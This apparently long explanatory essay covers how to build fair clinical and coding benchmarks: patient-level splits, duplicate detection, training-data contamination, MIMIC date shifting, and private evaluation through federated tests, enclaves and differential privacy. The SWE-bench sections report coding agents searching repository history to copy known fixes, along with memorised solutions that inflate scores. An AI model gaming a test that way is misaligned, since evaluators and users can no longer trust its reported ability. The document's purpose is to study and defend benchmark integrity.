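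### How to look for overlap

The simplest check is hashing, which converts each record into a short code. Identical records always get the same code, so comparing codes finds exact duplicates. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) checked the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 datasets of time series such as heart traces and sensor readings. In 17 of them, at least one test series was identical to a training series, and in one of those datasets, 37% of the test series were.

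Changing one character in a text changes its hash, so comparing hashes won't match an edited draft to the original. It can also miss duplicates of a note that were de-identified differently. MIMIC-III replaces a name with a numbered tag, while MIMIC-IV uses three underscores, so a discharge summary that contains a name will have different hashes in the two releases.

Word-sequence overlap can find near-duplicates. The program lists every run of, say, three words in each text and calculates the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of runs the texts share divided by the number of different runs in both together. Take these two lines:

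- no chest pain overnight continue heparin drip
- no chest pain overnight stop heparin drip

Each sentence has five three-word runs. They share two, "no chest pain" and "chest pain overnight", and there are eight different runs in all, so the similarity is 2/8, or 0.25. With single words instead of runs, it is 6/8, or 0.75. Bedi and colleagues used single words and counted sentences as near-duplicates at 0.8 or above, so this pair would fall just below their threshold. In a sentence of ten different words, however, changing one word gives 9/11, or 0.82, so the two versions would count as near-duplicates even if the change was from "continue" to "stop".

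The example hospital has 8,000 × 2,000 = 16 million pairs of training and test admissions to compare. MinHash makes this manageable by reducing each text to a short list of numbers, designed so that the share of matching numbers in two lists approximates the Jaccard similarity. Then only pairs whose lists partly match need a closer comparison. But templates cause false matches, because they make different patients' notes look related. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) found that about 87.5% of the text a model had memorised from the section on symptoms by body system was templated.

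Embedding similarity can detect reworded text. A model converts each text or image into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a program measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. This can match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", but it also matches different patients who have the same illness or went to the same hospital. With the slide encoder from the pathology audit, similarity averaged 0.23 for slides from different hospitals, 0.74 for different patients at one hospital, and 0.90 for slides of one patient. A cut-off that catches most pairs from the same patient could therefore also flag many pairs from different patients.

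Lineage tracing follows each item back to the record it came from, without comparing content. Boulila and colleagues compared it with MinHash, which searches for similar text, on 262,276 Reddit entries about mental health. Of these, 113,081 were altered copies made to enlarge the dataset. After a random split, MinHash flagged 29.1% of test entries as near-duplicates of training entries, while tracing linked 50.2% to the training set. Tracing also linked 30.0% of the test entries that MinHash did not flag. These figures imply that MinHash found somewhat less than 60% of the linked entries. But tracing finds only the relationships that someone recorded, and the team could not check whether the same people had written entries on both sides of the split.

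### When repeated records belong in the test

Keeping all related records on one side of the split is enough to prevent leakage, so the builder doesn't have to delete duplicates. A help desk may get the same password question every day, and a test that includes it only once would give too much weight to rare problems. If the builder keeps the repeats, any margin of error should reflect that 50 tickets about one server failure are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

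The same applies to text within a patient's file. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks*, removed repeated text in stages from about four million notes. Removing repeats within a note and standard sentences with no clinical content, such as confidentiality notices, shortened the collection by less than 2%, while removing all repeated text shortened it by 41%. Most of the repetition therefore seems to have had clinical content. An allergy may be in every note because every doctor needs to know about it. A system in real use would have to find the one new sentence among the old ones.

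*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) is a sensible example to follow for a test on long files. It removed exact duplicate notes, left partly copied text as it was, and kept only one admission per patient. Another option is to label the repetition. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (Weng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared each note with earlier ones sentence by sentence and gave its model the old and new text separately.

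Removing patients entirely can also distort a test. Johnson and colleagues removed 6,636 people to create the CareVue subset, and they warn that the removal biases the subset towards deaths. Patients who died before 2008 could not appear in MIMIC-IV, so they stayed in the subset, while many who survived came back later and were removed.

Sometimes the test should include people from the training set. Swelam and colleagues distinguish between recognising a condition in new people, which requires a split by person, and recognising a known person, which requires new recordings of people in the training set. A hospital model falls between the two because it will be used on both new and returning patients. If the example hospital wants to know how well its model will work next year, it could train on admissions up to the end of 2024, test on those from 2025, and report results for new and returning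 patients separately. If it wants to know how well the model works on patients who weren't in the training data, it has to split by patient.

### Why the builder needs a patient key

Splitting by patient is easy if all of a patient's records carry the same code. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026), for example, could confirm that no patient in a set of chest X-rays crossed the official split. Rare conditions may be unevenly divided between the two sides, but the builder can correct for that. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) generated 50 splits of ChestX-ray14 by patient and kept the one in which the frequencies of 14 findings were most similar on both sides.

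Deleting the codes to protect privacy makes this check impossible. The same study used VinDr-CXR, whose test set of 3,000 X-rays has no patient identifiers, so it had to treat each X-ray as a different patient. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) grouped near-identical images where patient codes were missing, and acknowledges that two dissimilar images of one patient could still end up on different sides of the split. Swelam and colleagues could not check 65 of the 128 datasets in the UCR archive because information about the people or recording sessions was missing.

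Bedi and colleagues had the same difficulty with public datasets derived from MIMIC. They searched for distinctive passages of medical history and found likely repeat patients in six of 500 documents in one dataset and none in another. Removing the affected test documents hardly changed their results. But they don't know how many repeat patients the search missed, especially in short X-ray reports, so they don't claim that their test patients were independent.

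A lasting code creates a privacy risk, as the Italian decision on IQVIA showed, but deleting it protects patients less than it may seem to. Park and colleagues tested a method on MIMIC-III admissions already known to have a match in MIMIC-IV. Using only basic details and laboratory results, it ranked the correct match first among all 443,852 MIMIC-IV admissions more than 97% of the time. Linking the records doesn't reveal a name, but someone who can identify a patient in one release may be able to find the same patient in the other.

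A reasonable compromise is for the hospital to keep the permanent key, use it to make the split, and publish a random group number for each patient, with new numbers for every benchmark. Outsiders can then check that no patient is on both sides of the split, but they can't use the numbers to link the benchmark to other datasets. Only the hospital can check for overlap between its releases, so it should do that before publishing a new one and report the number of shared patients.

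## Test records that the model may already have read

A builder who has both the training set and the test set can check them for shared patients or repeated text. With a large language model, the builder has only the test set. The developer trained the model on trillions of words, many from the web, and usually doesn't publish a list of sources.

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It can raise a score, just as having the same patient's records on both sides of a split can, but the builder can't remove it by splitting the records differently. Cutting off internet access stops an AI agent from looking up answers during the test, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training.

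The effect is easiest to see when the training data are public. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier researchers found 108 exercises from APPS, a programming benchmark, in the training data of the open model StarCoder-7B. The model's success rate was 4.9 times higher on those exercises than on exercises with no confirmed leak. The ratio may overstate the effect, since exercises that people copy around the web could also be easier.

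### How records get into training data

Test records reach training data most directly through public release, because any crawler can collect a benchmark from an open website, and copies then spread. *AgentSeal*, an audit of all 731 public tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, found 12 whose content overlapped with a known training corpus and 234 with public copies of unknown date. The 12 are much stronger evidence of exposure, because a copy of unknown date may have appeared after a model's training ended, too late to influence that model.

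Hospital records are rarely on open websites, but questions derived from them can be. A research group with access to a gated database may publish a question set or a few sample items that quote the original notes. A web crawler can then collect those passages without access to the database.

Testing can also expose the items. To test a commercial model, the builder normally sends every question to the provider's servers. If the contract lets the provider train on prompts, the next version of the model may be trained on those questions. The reference answers usually stay with the builder, but they also go to the provider if the builder uses one of the provider's models to grade the replies.

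### How SWE-bench turns bug reports into tasks

The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark whose tasks come from GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. A project's repository contains its code and a history of changes, called commits. A user can report a bug in a post called an issue, and a programmer can then propose a fix in a pull request, often with tests that check it.

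OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how these records become test items. The builders paired resolved issues from 12 Python projects with the pull requests that fixed them. For each pair, the AI system receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. The grader runs two sets of tests that the system hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while the other checks that everything else still works.

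The original SWE-bench had 2,294 tasks. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks selected from 1,699 that software engineers had reviewed. Epoch AI, a research group, describes it as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known repositories. Those are also the repositories a model is most likely to have read, along with their fixes.

### Agents that looked up the fix

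Resetting the code to an earlier date doesn't necessarily remove the later history. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report that the repository copies in SWE-bench still contained future commits, including the fixes. Users reported the same problem in SWE-Bench Pro in 2025 and 2026. An agent could search the history and copy the fix, which is a form of temporal leakage.

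In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published by the coding software company Cursor, Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the known fix in 63% of the tasks it solved on SWE-Bench Pro. Scores fell sharply when the team sealed the history and restricted internet access.

Agents retrieve some fixes that they could have produced without retrieval. Dan and colleagues describe a model that copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, so only about a third of the original results depended on copying. The model may have remembered some of the 237 fixes from training.

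### What OpenAI found in February 2026

After the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI reported that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

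That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate among the other 362 tasks is unknown but probably lower, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard to pass. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue, so a programmer who fixes the bug with a differently named function fails.

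To look for contamination, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description and fix for each task and up to 15 turns to draw details out of three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash). All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. For one task, Gemini produced the new rule for valid usernames, with the correct line numbers, when given only the task's identifier. A separate check looked for cases in which GPT-5 had revealed too much. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks for which each model reproduced details, so the audit proves that contamination exists but doesn't measure how much it raised the scores.

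Contamination helps a model more when the tests are faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Memorizing the original fix can let a model pass an unfair test that would reject a different correct fix. The same could happen in a hospital benchmark if a clerk entered an odd diagnosis code and the builder used it as the reference answer. A model that had read the file would have an advantage over one that reasoned well.

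Two studies tested for memory in another way, by having models identify the files that needed fixing without seeing the code. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) found that models could do this from the issue text alone in up to 76% of cases. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) found that models were six times better at it on SWE-bench Verified than on comparison benchmarks. These results show that the models had learned about the projects, but not necessarily that they had memorized the fixes, since someone who has worked on a project for years could also guess the right file from a bug report.

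### What replaced SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Its contamination check had found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The top score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation for that reason, not because of contamination. OpenAI named no replacement, as The Decoder noted, and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers.

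Builders have since tried both repairing old tasks and writing new ones. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues released a version of SWE-Bench Pro with 391 tasks repaired and 89 removed. They deleted the later history from the repositories and let agents connect only to the AI model. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. But the code fixes that solve these tasks are older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions can't undo memorisation during training.

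One of the team's findings suggests that memory doesn't explain all of the results. In a task about listing installed applications, the hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". No system passed until the team corrected the instructions, and then all five did. A model that remembered the original fix could have passed the first time. Such tasks aren't a fair sample of the benchmark, though, because the team noticed them partly because models failed them.

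*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) took the other approach in November. Engineers wrote 100 change requests for projects they knew, with solutions they had never published. The team released 24 tasks and kept 76 private. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%. The gap between this score and 99.4% doesn't measure memorisation, because the team selected hard tasks and scored them differently.

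Writing new tasks avoids published answers, but the test is then no longer made from institutional records. The engineers wrote the requests for the benchmark, so the requests may differ from what a project's users would ask for. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench use real records and continually collect new issues. Their items are public from the start, so each one is useful only until developers train newer models.

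### Defences and their limits

A model's training cut-off is the date of the newest material in its training data. A model can't have memorized records created after that date, but those records may repeat or resemble older material that it has read. A hospital note from 2026 may repeat a medical history from 2019, and a new bug may resemble an old one. Vrdoljak and colleagues compared their tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates, but the code surrounding the tasks was public and the models had probably read it.

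For private records, the date of release matters more than the date of the event. If the example hospital has never shared a file from 2015, that file should be as new to the model as one from last week. Outsiders have to trust the hospital's account of where the file has been, including whether anyone has used it to test a commercial model.

Marker strings are random sequences of characters that a builder puts in every file of a benchmark. A developer can search for the marker and exclude from training any page that contains it. A tester can also check whether a model can complete the sequence. Grynets and colleagues put the same kind of string, a canary, in their answer key, but to track the flow of information during a test rather than training data. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for markers and password-protecting benchmark files.

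A marker works only if it stays with the text and the developer looks for it. Someone who copies a question into a blog post may leave the marker out. The original bug reports and fixes also stay on GitHub even if the SWE-bench files carry a marker. A model that can reproduce the marker was almost certainly trained on a benchmark file or a copy, but one that can't may still have been trained on the questions.

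Membership tests try to infer from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a particular item. Zhao and colleagues train a stand-in model on half of a benchmark's items, then record its behaviour on both halves, including how closely its code matches the reference solution, whether the code passes the tests, and the probability it assigns to its own output. They use these records to train a classifier to tell the two halves apart, then apply it to the model they want to check.

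On four small models, the new test's average AUROC across eight benchmarks was between 0.89 and 0.95. An older method that relied only on predictability had an accuracy of about 40–50%, no better than guessing. The new test also found more than 65% of the 108 leaked exercises in StarCoder's training data. This result is more realistic, because in the main experiment the researchers had recently trained the models on the leaked items, which probably leaves a stronger trace than one page among trillions of words.

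The main experiment also assumed that half of the items had leaked. For one model, CodeGemma, the test found 85% of the leaked items, and 89% of the items it flagged had leaked. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 10.5% of the clean items. If only 100 items in a 2,000-item benchmark had leaked, a test with the same error rates would flag 85 leaked items and about 200 clean ones, so only about 30% of the flagged items would have leaked. Such a test can suggest that a benchmark contains leaked items, but it is too unreliable for choosing which items to delete.

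Membership tests are harder to use on hospital records. Zhao and colleagues' method needs the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of its output, which not every provider supplies. It also uses the pass rate on software tests, and a discharge summary has nothing equivalent. To run the check on a commercial model, the hospital would have to send the model the records it wants to keep private.

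Rewording each question without changing the answer takes less work. A large drop in the score suggests that the model had memorised the original wording. If the score doesn't drop, that is only weak evidence that the model hasn't read the records, because a model that remembers what happened to a patient can still answer a reworded question. Developers can also train on paraphrases, which a search for matching phrases would miss. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's Llama 4 gained from this practice. In medicine, a clinician also has to check that the new wording hasn't changed the case.

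Wohnig and colleagues recommend keeping test items secret, replacing some in every round, and publishing the retired ones for inspection. They acknowledge that private tests give a great deal of power to whoever runs them, because outsiders can't see how the items were selected or scored. Institutions can further reduce the items' exposure by running the test in their own secure environment.

### How date shifting hides the calendar

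A tester who wants to use only records from after a model's cut-off needs to know each record's date, which de-identification often removes.

In MIMIC-IV, date shifting moves each patient's dates into the future by a separate random number of days. PhysioNet warns that different patients are "not temporally comparable". For example, two patients with admissions dated 2130 may have been admitted in different years.

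Suppose two patients each have one admission:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| True date | 10 March 2010 | 5 June 2018 |
| Random shift | 60,000 days | 45,000 days |
| Released date | 18 June 2174 | 19 August 2141 |
| Released year group | 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 |

Patient B came to the hospital eight years after patient A, but the released dates put B almost 33 years before A. A researcher who trains a model on admissions dated before 2150 and tests it on later ones would train on patient B, from 2018, and test on patient A, from 2010.

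If the date shifts are spread evenly, a patient from 2009 is as likely to end up in the test set as one from 2018, so splitting by released date is close to splitting patients at random. Such a split can still be a fair test for some purposes, but it can't show whether a model trained on past patients works on future ones. Ramadan and colleagues, for example, split MIMIC-IV by admission date. If they used the released dates, their split would have mixed the years, though this wouldn't undermine their finding about billing codes.

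The last row of the table offers a partial solution. Each patient in MIMIC-IV has an anchor year, which PhysioNet describes as a shifted year between 2100 and 2200, and a three-year group that contains the true year it stands for. In an example from MIMIC's documentation, a patient's anchor year of 2153 stands for some year from 2008 to 2010, so that patient's admission in 2154 took place between 2009 and 2011.

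A researcher can use these ranges to train on older admissions and test on newer ones, as long as the ranges don't overlap, but can't order two patients from the same range by date. The previous version of the database revealed the day of the week and the season instead. According to MIMIC's documentation, the team switched to approximate years so that researchers could study changes in care. As a result, nobody can use the new version to compare weekend and weekday admissions.

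Dates grouped into three-year ranges are often too coarse to show whether a record postdates a model's training data. Suppose the training data end in June 2024 and a hospital labels its records "2023–2025" or "2026–2028". If admissions are spread evenly, half the records in the first group came after the cut-off, but a tester who sees only the labels can't tell which ones. The tester has to discard the whole group and wait for records from 2026.

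### Splitting by date without publishing dates

The hospital could release each patient's true year. This is precise enough for many tests, and HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule allows it. But a single year makes a patient easier to identify than a three-year group does. If six patients in a three-year group fit a description, only about two will fit it in any one year.

Giving the true year of every admission is riskier when the data also preserve the intervals between admissions. Suppose a patient has two admissions 17 days apart, the first labelled 2014 and the second 2015. The first must have been between 15 and 31 December 2014, which largely undoes the date shift. Releasing only the year of each patient's first admission avoids this problem.

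The example hospital could also split its admissions by true date, at the end of 2024, before shifting the dates. It would then label each published admission only as training or test. This gives an exact calendar split while revealing only which side of the boundary each admission falls on. A patient with admissions shortly before and after the boundary would be exposed in the same way as the patient with the two year labels, so the hospital should keep such patients out of one of the sets. If it wants a separate score for returning patients, it can calculate that privately.

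Outsiders can't check such a split, so the hospital has to certify it. It could state when the first test admission took place, when it first shared any of the records, and who checked the original dates. Wohnig and colleagues propose that test organisers publish a hash of the items before the test begins and reveal a random sample of them later. A hospital could make its certification more credible by doing this with its list of items and true dates, showing the sample to an independent auditor instead of the public. If the hospital had changed the list in the meantime, the hash would no longer match.

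The hash proves only that the list stayed the same, so the auditor still has to compare the sample with the hospital's live records. The hospital also shouldn't publish a separate hash for each bare date. Fifteen years contain fewer than 5,500 dates, so anyone could hash every one and see which match. Adding a long secret random string to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

For most hospitals, the best choice is probably to split the records by date before shifting the dates, and to have someone independent certify the result. Hospitals can still give coarse year groups to researchers who want to study changes in care. But the boundary is fixed. A model with a mid-2026 cut-off could have been trained on any 2025 record that was public by then, and only the hospital can draw a new boundary for that model, because only it still has the true dates.

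## Testing a model without releasing the records

Suppose the example hospital has kept its 2,000 test admissions private and wants to know how well a commercial language model can predict deaths from them. The model runs on its developer's servers, so the hospital would have to send the records there. To run the test on its own computers, the hospital would need the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Developers rarely share them, because anyone with a copy could use the model without paying.

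OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, argues in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that until 2026, one side always had to accept this risk. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a readable copy of a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark. Open-weight models avoid the problem because a hospital can download one and test it in private.

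For closed models, the available arrangements differ in who sees the records, who holds the model, and who can check the score.

| Arrangement | Who can read the records | Who holds the model | Who can check the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentialed access | approved researchers | the researchers, or a provider they use | other approved researchers |
| Hosted model with a no-retention contract | the hospital and, briefly, the provider | the provider | the hospital |
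| Test by the hospital's own staff | the hospital | the hospital | the hospital |
| Federated evaluation | each hospital reads its own | every participating hospital | each hospital, for its own records |
| Hardware-protected environment | the evaluator | the developer | both can check the code, but only the evaluator can check the items |

### Access under an agreement

Researchers who want to use MIMIC must complete training in research ethics and HIPAA and sign a data use agreement. Under PhysioNet's terms, they may not try to identify any person or institution in the data or share their access with anyone. They must report any passage that might identify someone, and if they publish results, they must also publish their code. These duties continue after the agreement ends.

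This arrangement allows the most scrutiny, because any approved researcher can rerun a published test or look for wrong labels. But it relies on promises, and the hospital has no technical means of stopping someone from copying a file. Approval can also be slow. In June 2026, PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) warned of significant delays because of staffing changes. PhysioNet blocks users in or affiliated with China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela from certain datasets under a US data security rule, according to its *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program*.

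The agreement bars researchers from sending the data to a third party, including through a hosted language model's interface. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (April 2023) nevertheless suggested specific services, such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI with human review switched off. PhysioNet's stricter *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) endorses no service and strongly recommends running a model locally. Researchers who use a cloud service must make sure that it doesn't retain the data, train on it, or let staff read it.

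The newer notice repeats the ban on sending data through such interfaces but allows it under certain conditions. It seems to treat a service as an extension of the researcher's own computer if the service keeps no data and shows it to nobody. But PhysioNet warns that it can't verify what outside services do, and that a service advertising "zero data retention" may still log or cache data.

A hospital that signs its own no-retention contract has the same difficulty, because the provider's machines still process readable records and the hospital can't inspect the provider's logs. If records ended up in a later model's training data by accident, the hospital would probably never find out.

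### Tests run by the hospital's own staff

The hospital can keep control by having its own staff run the test. Miranda, Yan and colleagues did this in Amsterdam, comparing several open-weight models with GPT-4o on 102 intensive care notes (*Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, 2026). They report that no private data left the hospital's premises, but also that they used GPT-4o through a cloud provider. "Premises" therefore presumably includes rented servers, which makes this partly a test under contract.

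In-house testing requires computers, engineers and clinicians, and outsiders have to trust the result the hospital reports. Developers can submit closed models for the hospital to run, as they do for MedHELM's private benchmarks, but they have to trust the hospital with those models.

Some platforms hide only the answers. *MedBench v4* (2025), a Chinese medical benchmark, either sends randomised questions to a hosted model or lets users download a random selection and upload their predictions. The correct answers stay on the server. This works for exam-style questions, but it doesn't protect patients when the questions come from hospital records, because most of the private information is in the questions.

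### Sending the model to the hospitals

In federated evaluation, each institution runs the model on its own records and shares only the scores. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known platform. A benchmark committee defines the clinical task and supplies code that converts each hospital's files to a common format and checks them. Developers submit their models as software packages. Each hospital downloads the packages, runs the models on its own computers, and uses the committee's scoring code to compare the predictions with its own labels. It then decides whether to upload the scores. MedPerf's central server stores neither patient data nor models.

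This is safer than federated training, in which hospitals build a model together by exchanging changes to its weights. A few scores contain far less information about patients than millions of changed weights. The model can also run without a network connection, so the hospital can see exactly what comes out.

In a 2022 brain tumour challenge, hospitals on six continents used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 sites. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the platform, reports a later study in which about ten academic medical centres validated a tumour model trained on more than 10,000 MRI exams.

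The main weakness is that every hospital gets a copy of the model, a risk to developers that Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that MedPerf could also test models available only through a provider's interface, but this would send patient data to the provider, which federated evaluation was meant to avoid. They also note that legal agreements between hospitals often take several months and hope that standard terms will shorten this.

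*Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) compares MedPerf with other systems. It notes that each benchmark must supply its own code for making hospitals' data comparable, and rates MedPerf's support for this as only partial. If one hospital counts a transfer to a hospice as a discharge and another counts it as a death, the same model can get different scores for that reason alone. A hospital could also decline to upload an embarrassing result, so the committee should publish both how many sites ran the test and how many reported a score.

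### A sealed environment for both sides

Trask and colleagues tried to protect the model and the test at the same time. They used a secure enclave, a computing environment whose memory the processor encrypts so that whoever operates the machine can't read it. A double-blind evaluation has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, while the evaluator prepares the test items and the scoring code.
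2. One of them starts and pays for an enclave on a cloud service. This gives that party only one extra power, to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of all the software it is running.
4. If necessary, each side uploads a mock version of its model or benchmark, so that the other can write code that fits it.
5. Both upload their real files and code through encrypted connections, and may black out secret parts of the code.
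6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they agreed should have it.

The signed hash in the third step is called an attestation. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each side also sends a fresh random number that the attestation must include, which stops anyone from reusing an old one. If the software is open source, either side can build it independently and check that its hash matches the signed one.

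Blacked-out code needs another safeguard, because a hidden line could copy the test items to the developer. The software checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of these can send data out. The evaluator then knows that the code can't leak the items, even without learning how the model works.

Attestation doesn't prove that the developer uploaded the model its customers use. The evaluator can't see the weights, so a developer could submit a special version. Comparing the enclave's and the public service's answers to some harmless questions would be a useful check.

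### What the pilot protected

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first real use in August 2026. AVERI, an institute that audits AI systems, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, taken from an MLCommons reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private prompts. A 2024 trial had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset.

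In the AVERI test, the model's full answers left the enclave, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them. A hospital could do the same with its own records, since the answers would go back to people who already have the files. But the hospital would have to limit any output shared with the developer to totals, because a model's answers can repeat parts of a patient's record.

Trask and colleagues say encryption slows the work by less than 5%, a figure from a 2023 article by the chip maker NVIDIA, not from the pilot. They don't report a price. The slowest part of the work was negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. The pilot needed only one graphics processor, but the largest models would need many connected machines, which the team has not tried yet.

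The pilot also fell short of the design in three ways. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted code that nobody outside Google had inspected. Outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system. And Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. Because Google also owned the model and ran the data centre, AVERI's protection from Google depended partly on Google. The announcement's claim that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is stronger than this setup can support. Running the test on another company's cloud, with independent verification, would be a better demonstration.

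### Attacks on enclaves

Attacks disclosed in 2025 cast doubt on Trask and colleagues' claim that a cloud provider couldn't recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two of them, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a small device between a memory module and its slot. Current enclaves encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way every time, so an attacker using TEE.fail can look for repeated values and use them to work out secrets. Preventing this requires new hardware.

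According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail can extract the key that certifies machines that use Intel's TDX, the processor technology in the Google pilot. An attacker with this key could probably make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. The paper also presents a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from one generation of AMD server processors.

The memory attacks require access to the machine, so they are much harder in a guarded data centre. But the guards work for the cloud operator, so they offer little protection if the evaluator is worried about the operator itself.

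Ordinary software mistakes can be just as serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of an enclave system for processing private messages. The auditors found 28 problems, including eight serious ones that could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections, and the article explains how they were fixed. Using an enclave is still much better than sending readable records to a provider, but a hospital should de-identify the records before uploading them, so that a successful attack reveals less.

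Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports a related trial in which researchers ran MedPerf in Google's protected environment to test brain tumour models on real, private MRI scans from several countries. Hospitals, developers and Google could not see the scans or the model code during the test. This removes the main weakness of the original MedPerf, which gave hospitals a usable copy of the model, but the scans now have to enter Google's cloud. One model was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another, a difference that a test at a single hospital would have missed.

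### Synthetic records and differential privacy

A hospital could also publish synthetic records, which a model writes after learning the patterns in real ones. The patients in them are invented, but the model may repeat parts of real files that it memorised. Differential privacy can limit this mathematically.

Let A be a procedure that uses data, such as training a model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record, and let S be any set of possible results. A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

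Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. Suppose a result has a 1% chance without Ms Smith's record. With ε = 1, adding her record can raise the chance to at most 2.7%, so someone who sees the result learns little about whether her record was in the data. With ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000, so the formula sets no useful limit on that result. Practical versions also allow a small probability, δ, of exceeding the limit.

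To train a model this way, the developer caps how much each record can change the weights at each step and then adds random noise. Nothing done later with the trained model can weaken the guarantee, unless someone goes back to the original data. But if a hospital releases several results from the same records, their ε values add up.

Useful models often need an ε of 5 to 10, which may be safer than it sounds. In June 2026, SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data, described a setting where the standard conversion from ε gave a 99% risk of a successful attack, but a more exact analysis showed that the risk was at most 26%. A hospital should therefore ask for the risk of a specific attack as well as the value of ε.

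The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each note is a record and a patient has five notes, ε = 1 per note becomes ε = 5 for the patient, and the factor rises from 2.7 to 148. Builders who want to protect patients have to group the notes by patient before training.

### Identifiers in the synthetic notes

Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, tested whether this protection keeps identifiers out of synthetic notes. They trained three language models on 1,304 clinical notes. They gave each model a list of key phrases from each note, with identifiers filtered out, and asked it to write a new note. The table shows how many of the 1,304 original notes had at least one identifier reappear in their synthetic version, averaged over three runs with the shorter lists of phrases.

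| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 32 | 30 | 29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13 | 16 | 19 | 25 |
| GPT-2 Large | 15 | 20 | 28 | 49 |

Even the strictest setting left identifiers in about 2% of Llama 3.1's notes, almost the same as with no protection. For GPT-2, it prevented about two-thirds of the cases. (No real patient was exposed, because the collection's names and other identifiers were already realistic substitutes.)

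Sarkar and colleagues explain that differential privacy hides whether a whole note was in the training data, but does not guarantee that every name is removed. A model can meet the mathematical limit and still produce a name it learned elsewhere. In one of their examples, the original patient worked at "Alaska Air". The key phrases included "continues to work at Alaska", and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines".

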